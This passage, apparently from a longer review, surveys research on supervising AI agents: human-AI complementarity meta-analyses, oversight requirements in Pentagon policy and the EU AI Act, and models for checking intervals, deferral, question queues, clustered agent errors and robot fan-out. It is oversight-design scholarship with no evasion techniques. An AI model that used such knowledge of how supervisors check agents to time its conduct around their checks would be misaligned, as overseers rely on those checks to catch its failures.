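Complementarity, meaning that person and machine together do better than either alone, looks like a criterion that everyone could accept. It only requires comparing the team's results with each member's, not deciding how much of one aim to give up for another.

Suppose the developer judges 80% of proposed fixes correctly, a checking program judges 90% correctly, and the two together judge 86% correctly. Out of every hundred fixes, the pair gets 6 more right than the developer would alone, but 4 fewer than the program would alone.

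The right comparison depends on what the company could do instead. If the law requires a person to approve every fix, the company cannot use the program alone, and 86% is an improvement. If the program could run unsupervised, the company is paying for her time and getting more errors than it would without her.

Even then, accuracy may be the wrong measure. If 2 of the program's 10 errors are grave and none of the team's 14 are, and a grave error counts as *G* ordinary ones, the program's errors total 8 + 2*G* and the team's total 14. Leaving her time aside, the team is better whenever *G* is above 3. Complementarity avoids having to choose weights only if all errors are equally bad.

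The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

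The average combines two kinds of case with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

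Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion and when to trust the AI's. This plausible hypothesis matters because people made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations. It also suggests that a final human decision is least useful where the AI is strongest.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built an automated successor in which AI agents find papers and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The earlier figure for the second comparison was −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the change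 is not evidence that combinations are getting worse.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. For the other 91%, nobody can calculate whether the combination beat the AI. Most researchers have in effect adopted the easier baseline. The 171 results may also be unrepresentative, since researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks.

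Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, because such studies may differ from the rest in other ways. Their agents may also have misread some papers, and the human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. They use Hedges' *g* to average gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, but warn that a common scale does not make these gains equivalent for practical decisions. For example, it does not show how much accuracy a developer should give up to work faster.

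### Why good records do not guarantee a good team

Even if everyone agreed that a team should beat both its members, designers could not guarantee it with a sensible rule for combining their opinions. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved this for yes-or-no questions under these assumptions:

- Each member states a probability that the answer is yes and is calibrated, which means that the answer is yes in 90% of the cases the member rates at 90%, and so on.
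- A fixed rule without any randomness turns the stated probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or by trusting the more confident member.
- All errors count equally.
- Nobody knows how the members' opinions and the truth vary together, and the members' errors need not be independent.

Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member in any situation. They proved that every reliable rule in effect always follows the same member. The only real exception is that the rule may follow another member who is certain, with a stated probability of exactly 0 or 1. Any other rule that sometimes beats both members must sometimes do worse than both.

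In an invented example, the developer and the checking program each rate two batches of 100 proposed fixes, giving every fix either a 90% or a 40% chance of being sound.

| Developer's rating | Program's rating | Fixes in each batch | Sound in batch 1 | Sound in batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 72 | 64 |
| 90% | 40% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | 90% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | 40% | 12 | 8 | 0 |

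In each batch, the developer rates 80 fixes at 90%, of which 72 are sound, and 20 at 40%, of which 8 are sound, so she is calibrated. If she accepts the fixes she rates at 90% and rejects the others, she correctly accepts 72 and correctly rejects 12, which makes her right about 84. The program has the same record.

If they trust whoever is more confident, they accept every fix that either rates at 90%, and they are right about 72 + 4 = 76 fixes in batch 1 and 64 + 16 + 12 = 92 in batch 2. If they accept a fix only when both rate it at 90%, they are right about 92 in batch 1 and 76 in batch 2. Each rule does better than both members in one batch and worse than both in the other, and neither member can tell from their own record which batch they are looking at.

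The developer could find out by keeping a log of which member was right when the two disagreed. "Learning to defer" methods use this kind of joint data, and Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires something like it unless the members' errors are independent. Another option, which uses the exception for certainty, is to have one member decide everything and the other step in only to correct an obvious mistake. Being 95% sure is not enough for this, because the other member's disagreement may itself mean that the 95% is too high.

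Good teams are therefore still possible under the theorem, but each member's accuracy and calibration are not enough to justify designers adopting the same combining rule everywhere.

Later work examines what a team needs to succeed. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that no way of combining two members' opinions can beat the better member once their errors are too strongly correlated. Its formulas closely predicted team accuracy on two sets of images. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers a person who neglects the overlap between her information and the machine's. If the overlap is small, the machine's advice always improves on her own judgment, but the pair beats the machine alone only when the machine's precision is below a threshold.

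*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting the models to make different errors from people had limited effect. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) had a more encouraging result with a different task, in which a person and an AI jointly build a list of possible answers instead of choosing one. Their lists were consistently better than those of either alone. But a developer who has to accept or reject a fix still needs a single answer.

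### Good enough instead of best

Another way around the missing rate of exchange is to require an arrangement that is good enough rather than the best. Law and military policy already do this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they do not have to control it by hand.

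As the 2018 white paper explained, the directive sets no fixed level. It requires adequate training for operators, an interface that trained people readily understand, and tests of whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Three senior officials must approve any weapon that the review covers before formal development and again before the military fields it, so in practice they largely decide what counts as "appropriate". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

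The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks. Under Article 14, a supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. The Act requires these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

Sterz and colleagues read the article as setting a minimum level of effectiveness but find its list of requirements uneven. A stop button is concrete, while a proper understanding of the system's limits is open to many interpretations. Technical standards may make the vaguer requirements more specific, but courts will still have to judge in each case whether the oversight was effective, without a definition of "effective".

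To fill the gap, Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, all of which a supervisor must meet:

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or undo its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or if the job is so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
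- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and a conflicting goal such as a deadline does not get in the way.

These conditions help to diagnose failures. Most participants in the experiment with planted defects could have edited the agent's code but did not know that anything was wrong with it, so a stronger stop button would not have helped them. A weighted score could hide this problem by letting a high mark for power offset a low mark for knowledge.

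Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their conditions vague about how much power or knowledge a supervisor needs, because a factory robot and a program that ranks university applicants require different things. They describe effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a supervisor effective if she is effective enough for her context. They write that how much is enough is an important question, but they leave it open. The four conditions also put no limit on cost, so a firm with ten people watching every agent could meet them.

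Whether design A or B passes depends on the limits the standard sets. If it allows no grave errors per 100 tasks and up to 90 minutes of attention, only B passes. If it allows one grave error and 30 minutes, only A passes. If it allows one grave error and 60 minutes, both pass, and the developer can choose either. Setting the limits requires much the same judgment as choosing *G* and *m*.

Limits may still be easier to agree on. People who would never agree on a value for *G* may all reject a design that charges customers twice. A regulator can also enforce that limit without knowing how much a firm values a minute of its developers' time.

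## Models that calculate how much to supervise

Once someone has chosen the weights or set the limits, engineers can try to calculate the right amount of supervision, and they have been building models for this for more than fifty years. But the most widely accepted model of a person working with a machine describes someone steering by hand, and it depends on conditions that supervisors rarely have.

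### The crossover model

In a tracking task, a person watches a screen that shows how far a dot is from its target (the error) and moves a stick to bring the dot back while the target wanders unpredictably. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, compared recordings of a highly trained instructor pilot using several kinds of control. When the stick set the dot's speed, the pilot's hand movements were nearly a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the dot's acceleration, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

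The pilot had adapted to each machine so that pilot and machine together behaved in much the same way. With either stick, the dot moved towards the target at a speed proportional to the error a moment before:

speed of the dot at time *t* = *k* × (error at time *t* − τ).

Here τ is the delay and *k*, the crossover frequency, measures how quickly the person and machine together correct an error. Engineers write the same relation as the product of the person's response and the machine's, which for movements of frequency ω is *k*e^(−jωτ)/(jω), where j is the square root of −1.

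Engineers can use this to predict instability. If *k* × τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, corrections come so late that they add to the error, and the dot swings ever wider. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, *k* can go up to about 11 per second, but with a delay of 0.43 seconds, only to about 3.7. A designer who gives a pilot an acceleration control therefore knows in advance that the pilot will have to correct errors more gently. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the same trade-off, in which a stronger response fixes errors faster until the delay makes it unstable.

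Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual Control Cybernetics*, write that the field has "accepted, universal models" only for this extremely simple task. Several things make it tractable:

- The person sees only the error and cannot predict the target, so she can only react.
- She is well trained, gives the task her full attention, and has one plain goal, to keep the error small.
- She makes corrections all the time, so researchers get plenty of data and can average it, assuming that her behaviour stays the same.
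- Many other ways of responding would make the dot swing out of control, so she has little choice.

The model works less well when these conditions change. A driver who can see the road ahead steers by both the coming bend and her present position, and countless ways of weighing the two would produce the same steering. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (Mulder et al., 2019) calls the crossover model the most common one but "severely limited" for realistic tasks.

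The developer's job meets hardly any of these conditions. Her agents may go for hours without an error, her screen doesn't show how wrong they are, and she decides when to check them.

### How often to check

Deciding when to look has a simple model of its own. Suppose an agent fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure costs *h* for every hour until she finds it. A check costs *c*, and she checks every *T* hours. A failure is equally likely to happen at any moment between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 hours on average and costs *hT*/2. Adding the cost of the checks gives

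cost per hour ≈ *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

A longer interval makes checking cheaper and failures more expensive. The total is lowest when −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2 = 0, which gives

best *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)), at a cost of √(2*c*λ*h*) per hour.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes of the developer's time (*c* = 2), the agent fails once in ten hours (λ = 0.1), and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed adds 40 minutes to her repair work (*h* = 40). The best interval between checks is √(4/4) = 1 hour. She then loses 2 minutes an hour to checks and 2 to failures. The two losses are always equal at the best interval, so if she spends far more time checking than repairing, she is probably checking too often.

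The result is approximate if a second failure does no extra harm while the first is still there. In this example, the loss from failures would then be about 3% smaller than the formula gives.

She will rarely know λ exactly, but moderate errors in her estimate add little to the time she loses. If λ is really 0.4, she loses 2 + 8 = 10 minutes an hour with hourly checks, compared with 8 on the best schedule, a check every half hour. In general, if her interval is *r* times the best one, she loses (*r* + 1/*r*)/2 times the minimum. Because the best interval depends on the square root of λ*h*, a fourfold error in λ*h* makes *r* equal to 2 and increases the loss by 25%. A hundredfold error makes *r* equal to 10 and the loss about five times the minimum.

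That ratio is the same in both directions, but the amount of time wasted is different. If the agent fails once in a thousand hours, she loses 2.02 minutes an hour with hourly checks, compared with 0.4 at best, so she wastes less than two minutes an hour. If it fails ten times an hour, she loses 202 minutes of work an hour with hourly checks, compared with 40 at best.

This gives her a reason to lean towards the higher estimate when she is unsure. The cost rises linearly with λ, so she should base *T* on the average of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.4, the average is about 0.2 and she should check every 42 minutes. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats an unknown failure probability more cautiously, using a "minimax" schedule, the one with the least bad worst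 case.

That paper also treats frequent checks as a density, in checks per hour, that can vary over time. For the developer's agent, this gives √(λ*h*/(2*c*)) checks an hour, so she should check twice as often when the agent becomes four times as likely to fail.

The model covers only harm that grows while nobody is looking. For actions that cause harm immediately, such as emailing a customer, the supervisor needs a rule about what the agent may do without asking.

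### Checks that miss failures

People can also look straight at a failure and miss it. If each check finds an existing failure with probability *d*, it takes 1/*d* checks on average to find it. The failure then lasts (1/*d* − ½)*T* hours instead of *T*/2, and the best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c* / (λ*h*(1/*d* − ½))).

In the experiment with planted defects, programmers fixed 39% of the silent ones. If the developer's checks are no better than that, the best interval between them falls from 60 minutes to about 30, and the time she loses doubles to about 8 minutes an hour.

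This calculation assumes that she has the same chance of finding the failure each time she looks. But somebody who did not think to test a refund on Monday will probably not think of it on Tuesday. Suppose instead that 39% of failures are obvious to her and she will never notice the others. Frequent checks then do not help her find the rest, and the best interval is √(2*c*/(*d*λ*h*)), or about 96 minutes. The same catch rate can therefore justify checking every half hour or every hour and a half, depending on why she misses failures.

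She can also check more closely. If she could find 90% of failures by spending 4 minutes on each check instead of 2, she would need to check only every 77 minutes and would lose about 6 minutes an hour instead of 8. The best time between checks depends on how closely she checks, and vice versa, so she has to choose both together.

### What people do when they choose the interval

Sheridan studied a version of the problem in which nothing breaks but information goes out of date. A supervisor looks at a process, resets the controls accordingly, and waits while the process drifts. To decide how long to wait, she estimates the value of another look. She works out how much she would gain by responding to each thing the look might show, then averages those gains, weighted by probability. She should look again when the average gain exceeds what she would lose by looking.

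Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, tested whether people behave like this. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared difference between the signal and their setting. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when these were optimal.

A long interval can be best because a signal like this varies only within a limited range. Once the supervisor's last sample is so old that it predicts no better than the signal's long-run average, waiting longer does no further harm. People may find this hard to accept because it means deliberately not looking when they know least.

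Sheridan and Rouse also calculated which values of the task's parameters would have made each person's choices closest to optimal, and used the gap between these and the true values to measure how far the person was from optimal. In the developer's model, checking twice as often as necessary costs only 25% extra. But a designer who calculates a schedule should not assume that supervisors will follow it.

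### When to act, ask or hand over

With a checking schedule, the supervisor starts every interaction, but the machine can also decide when to involve her. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, the program did nothing, asked her whether she did, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

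Horvitz based the choice on expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal *G*, and let *u*(*A*, *G*) be the value of acting when she does, and so on for the other three combinations. Then

- acting is worth *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, not *G*);
- not acting is worth *p* × *u*(not *A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not *A*, not *G*).

The expected values of acting and of holding back are each a straight line in *p*, the probability that the user wants the action. The lines cross at a threshold, *p*\*, and the program should act above it and hold back below it. If acting brings a benefit *B* when the user wants it and does harm *H* when she does not, the threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*).

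For example, the developer's agent may be considering an unrequested change to a shared file. The change saves her 5 minutes if she wants it and takes her 45 minutes to undo if she does not, so the agent should make it only if *p* is above 45/50, or 0.9.

Now suppose that a question takes 2 minutes of her time and always gets the right answer. Asking is better than doing nothing when 5*p* > 2, and better than acting when 45(1 − *p*) > 2. The agent should therefore do nothing if *p* is below 0.4, ask if it is between 0.4 and about 0.96, and act if it is higher. If she is concentrating on something else and the interruption takes 5 minutes of her time, asking is never better than doing nothing, so the agent should go back to the single threshold of 0.9.

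Horvitz's approach adjusts supervision to the stakes and to how busy the person is, but it depends on accurate probabilities. If an unwanted action, such as deleting a live database, would waste 10,000 minutes, the agent should act without asking only if *p*, the probability that the person wants the action, is above 0.9998. Verifying that an agent is right that often when it is that sure would take many thousands of comparable cases.

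Learning to defer applies similar reasoning to judgments instead of actions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deciding, case by case, whether a model or a person should act. The basic rule is to hand a case to the person if her expected errors plus the cost of her time are less than the model's expected errors.

For example, suppose that sorting a bug report wrongly wastes 20 minutes, and that the developer takes 1.5 minutes to read a report and sorts 5% of them wrongly. Sorting a report herself takes an average of 1.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.5 minutes, including the time wasted by errors. If the program has a 15% chance of getting an unusual report wrong, its errors waste an average of 3 minutes, so she should sort that report herself. If it has a 2% chance of getting a routine report wrong, the average is 0.4 minutes, so she should leave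 that report to the program.

Programs learn this rule from past cases in which they can compare the person's answer with their own. The basic version treats each case as if no others were waiting, but when one person supervises several agents, the queue can change the best decision. Later researchers have included queues and delayed feedback.

### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment to ask the same person a question. One, building a sales report, asks which time zone defines a business day. The other, building a checkout, asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might already be in the project's files.

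The model divides time into short periods. In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing fact, do work that does not depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds before the person answers. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time. Each task's delay, each search, each question, and each answer carries a penalty, and the best policy has the lowest expected total penalty.

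Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure the next search has a 21% chance, and after four failures about 4%. At some point the agent should stop looking and ask. Wang and colleagues prove that for an agent with nothing else to do, this point comes after a fixed number of failures.

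An agent that still has other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep busy while it waits. In one example, the best policy for an agent with one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer to 75%, from 50% without that work. A manager who judged agents by how rarely they interrupt people would rate this agent lower, even though it uses her attention well.

The more surprising result concerns several agents. Suppose that the developer can always answer one question per period and that three of her agents are stuck:

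- Agent A's delay costs 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
- Agent B's delay costs 1, and a search has a 10% chance.
- Agent C's delay costs 0.5, and only she can answer its question.

| Agents waiting | Expected cost if she answers A first | Expected cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A, because delaying it does a lot of harm, and let B try a search. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first and let A search. 75% of the time, A will then no longer need her, and she can help C. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both have to wait for her.

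A score based only on each agent's own situation would have to rank A above B in one case and B above A in the other. Wang and colleagues use this contradiction to prove that no such score gives the best order for every set of tasks. In this example, the wrong order is less than 1% worse than the best order with two agents and about 4% worse with three. They also find that approximate scores can still be useful.

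An exact solution requires considering every combination of the agents' situations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each agent alone and for each pair. The "pairwise price" of a person's attention is the extra cost when two agents share her instead of each having their own person. For example, if she is available half the time and two agents that only she can help have delay costs of 4 and 1, she should help the one with the lower delay cost second. It then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. Their policy estimates the future cost of a decision by adding up the single-agent costs and all the pairwise prices, and chooses the decision with the lowest total.

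On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. On average, its cost was 18% below that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% below that of searching once and then asking, and 31% below that of asking in random order.

Most of that gain did not come from coordinating the agents. A simpler policy that weighed searching against asking for each agent but ignored the queue was only 1.24% above the optimum on average, but 21% above it in the worst case. Coordination matters more as agents compete for the person's attention. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower than the simpler policy's.

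The pairwise policy also performed fairly well with wrong inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates of how often searches succeed or how often the person is available, its average gap above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the gap was about 10% for one set of tasks. When the estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, the simpler policy did better on average.

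They also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with a scripted human who always gave the right answer. The agents made no mistakes in 640 choices. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11% less on average than the simpler one. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the 9% the model predicted.

These tests are good evidence that the pairwise method solves the problem as Wang and colleagues state it, but much weaker evidence that it would work for real supervisors. The model represents the person only by her availability and a penalty for interrupting her. The modeled person never gives a wrong answer, gets tired, or needs time to remember what an agent was doing. Wang and colleagues note that real people tend to check in for a session and answer several questions at once, while the person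 in their model is available at random.

### Errors that come in clusters

All the calculations so far assume that failures occur independently. AI agents' failures may not be independent, because an agent that has made a mistake may build on it. Yan and colleagues give an example from the log of a real coding agent. The agent tried to read a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a piece of the project's set-up was missing, although it had already looked at code that contained that piece.

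They distinguish action errors, such as trying to read the file in the wrong place, from state errors, such as the false report. To describe clusters, they use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*) d*N*ⱼ(*s*).

Here λᵢ(*t*) is the rate of type *i* errors at time *t*, and μᵢ is the rate without any earlier errors. *N*ⱼ counts past errors of type *j*, so the integral adds one term for each of them. The function φᵢⱼ gives the extra risk of a type *i* error at a given time after a type *j* error, and this extra risk decreases over time. In Yan and colleagues' full model, closer checking also reduces the extra risk.

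This can be combined with the checking formula to estimate how often the developer should check. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour and that each error raises the rate by 0.8, an increase that fades as e^(−2*t*), with *t* in hours. Just after an error, the rate is 0.9 and she should check every 20 minutes. If no more errors follow, the rate falls to about 0.21 after an hour, when she should check every 42 minutes, and after two hours she is nearly back to once an hour. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a check stops a cluster from growing, which would be a reason to check even more often.

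Yan and colleagues compared models with and without the history term on two sets of recorded agent runs to see whether past errors help predict later ones. They fitted the models to some runs and tested them on others.

| | Coding sessions | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 78 test sessions with 52 errors | 9,017 decisions with 270 failures |
| What the models predicted | when errors happen | whether each decision fails |
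| Gain from including past errors | 10.0 | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions |
| 90% interval for the gain | 3.0 to 17.6 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The gains are in nats, which measure the increase in the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to what actually happened. For the coding sessions, the gain is about 0.19 nats per error, roughly equivalent to giving each error a 21% higher probability. The improvement is modest but useful, and both intervals exclude zero.

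The analysis was exploratory, and deciding what counted as an error required interpretation. Yan and colleagues also excluded any session in which they could not resolve every doubtful event.

Task difficulty could also explain the clusters. A hard task produces errors throughout, so past errors would predict later ones even if none caused another. The comparison models accounted for several aspects of the context, such as the project and the age of the session, but probably not for everything that makes a task hard. Under either explanation, the developer should watch the agent more closely after an error, but correcting the error quickly prevents others only if errors cause more errors.

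Yan and colleagues then used the Hawkes process to work out when a person should take over. In their control model, either a person directs the project with AI help or an AI works alone. The supervisor chooses how closely to check and how urgently to switch between the two. The objective adds quality and progress and subtracts penalties for operation, checking, handovers and instability. A reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, learned a policy for making these choices.

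They tested this policy only in their own simulator, which they built so that checking works. When the AI started in control, the learned policy scored −93.6 (higher is better), compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping her in control throughout. The same program without a record of when past errors happened did worse from both starting points. But the record did not improve the policies from two other learning methods, so its value depends partly on the learning method.

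The policy was very sensitive to how strongly errors cause more errors. When the AI started in control, the policy gave the person control 46% of the time at the original strength, 0.9% when Yan and colleagues halved it, and 74% when they raised it by half. Recorded runs would therefore have to show both that errors cluster and how strongly one error causes another, and the predictive tests cannot establish that strength. The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens, which the participants in the experiment with planted defects did not.

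### What somebody has to supply

Besides an objective, each model needs facts about the machine and the person. Most entries in the detection column are assumptions, even though the checking formula can give intervals as different as 30 and 96 minutes for the same catch rate.

| Model | Objective | Failure rate | Detection | Human availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover model | Keep the tracking error small | Not needed, because the target moves all the time | The person sees the error continuously | Full attention |
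| Checking interval | Least time lost to checks and to failures that grow | λ, the same at all times | *d*, and whether she misses the same failures repeatedly | Whenever a check is due |
| Sampling, as in Sheridan and Rouse | Sampling cost plus squared error | How the signal varies | Each sample shows the signal correctly | Whenever she chooses to sample |
| Horvitz's thresholds | Values of the four outcomes, and the cost of a question | Probability that the user does not want the action | Her answer to a question is correct | Included in the cost of a question |
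| Learning to defer | Cost of errors and of the person's time | The machine's chance of error on each case | The person's chance of error on each case | Unlimited in the basic version |
| Wang and colleagues | Costs of delay, searches, questions and answers | Chance that each search fails | Answers and successful searches are always correct | Probability *a* in each period, with one answer at a time |
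| Yan and colleagues | Quality and progress, minus costs and instability | Normal error rate, and how much each error adds | The supervisor sees every error at once | She can take over after a random wait, at a cost |

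## Why the right amount of supervision is hard to fix in advance

Every model in the previous section depends on facts about the machine and the person, such as how often the machine fails and how many of its failures the person catches. Those facts can change, so a designer cannot rely on measuring them once to set the best amount of supervision.

There are three reasons to think the right amount of supervision usually can't be fixed in advance. First, it depends on how a system fails in a particular task and setting. Second, nobody can list those failures beforehand, because settings are open-ended and the gravest failures are rare. Third, the supervisor changes, partly as a result of supervising. Researchers have directly tested how the best amount depends on the setting, mostly with robots. The other two reasons rest on a mixture of argument, arithmetic and indirect evidence.

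### What happens to a robot when nobody attends to it

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University studied how many robots one person could run, starting with what happens to a single robot when its operator turns to something else. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines two quantities. Neglect time is how long, on average, an unattended robot's performance stays above a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, the operator then needs to return the robot to peak performance. A robot with a longer neglect time is more neglect-tolerant.

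The main experiment is in Crandall (2003), *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*. Forty people each guided two simulated robots at a time through mazes in ten-minute sessions. They used a joystick, gave one instruction at a time (such as "turn left at the next junction"), or placed a series of markers on a map for the robot to visit in order. In the sessions without a joystick, a participant who had finished with one robot could not return to it for a random period, and spent that time on the other robot or on mental arithmetic.

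Crandall measured a robot's performance at each moment by how fast it was approaching its goal, as a share of its top speed. A score of 1 means full speed towards the goal, and a negative score means the robot is getting further away. He also scored the complexity of the robot's surroundings from 0 to 1, based on how many junctions and how much clutter it met.

The table shows what happened to robots that took one instruction at a time. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes performance falls linearly and the designer will accept nothing below 0.3.

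| Complexity | Performance when the operator turned away | Performance later | Neglect time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.15 after 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | nearly 0 after about 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

The robot and its software were the same in both rows, but the operator could look away about six times as long in the simpler surroundings. The form of the instructions also mattered. At a complexity of 0.35, robots following a series of markers were still working at about 40% of capacity after half a minute, when the other robots had stopped or nearly stopped making progress.

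Neglect time also depends on the threshold. If the designer accepts 0.2 instead of 0.3, the two neglect times become about 27 and 6 seconds. So nobody can determine a robot's neglect time without first deciding how much bad performance is tolerable, which is part of choosing a criterion.

The simulated robots had noise-free sensors and motors, and Crandall warned against applying the numbers to real robots. He expected only the trends to carry over. In a small comparison of two kinds of joystick control, the simulator and a real robot showed similar trends.

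An average can mislead a supervisor too. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it reaches a tree and then waits. On any one trip it works perfectly until it stops. Its performance declines smoothly only when researchers average many trips, so an operator who comes back after the average neglect time will find that some robots stopped long ago. Designers can also lengthen neglect time without improving anything by making the robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the tree.

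### How many systems one person can run

While one robot works unattended, its operator can deal with others. If each of them needs her for the interaction time, she can fit in as many as the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the robot she started with gives the fan-out, the number of identical systems that one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

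Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the developer's time. She can help nine other agents before the first one needs her again, so the fan-out is 10. If each agent works for 2 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her time, the fan-out is 2.

Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise the number of agents one developer can supervise from 10 to 19. Improving the screen where the developer reads and answers may therefore help as much as improving the agent. But the two times are linked. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions would take so long that the operator would gain nothing.

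When the systems differ, Crandall and colleagues call a team feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Take the developer's three agents, with invented times:

- The front-end agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2.
- The agent writing tests runs for 30 minutes and then needs 1.
- The back-end agent, with its difficult bug, runs for only 3 minutes and then needs 4.

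While the back-end agent works alone for 3 minutes, she needs 2 + 1 = 3 minutes for the other two, so she can only just keep all three going. If a slightly harder feature makes the front-end agent's questions take 3 minutes instead of 2, she can no longer supervise all three.

Even the exact formula gives only an upper limit. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person running more robots has more to remember about each, so interaction time rises with the number of robots instead of staying fixed. There may also be too little work to reach that limit, since a third robot is no use when there are only two targets to find.

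### Waiting for someone who hasn't noticed

The most serious omission is waiting. The formula assumes that a system gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified two ways in which this fails. (The Mitchell here is Paul Mitchell, an engineer.) A drone may have to queue while its operator helps another one, or it may wait because she has not realised that anything is wrong. They added this waiting time to the formula:

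fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each agent waits 2 minutes for the developer to notice it or to finish with another agent, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated waiting times with a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Each person had one of four planning aids, ranging from a table of text to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone did one session with 7 unexpected changes of plan and another with 13.

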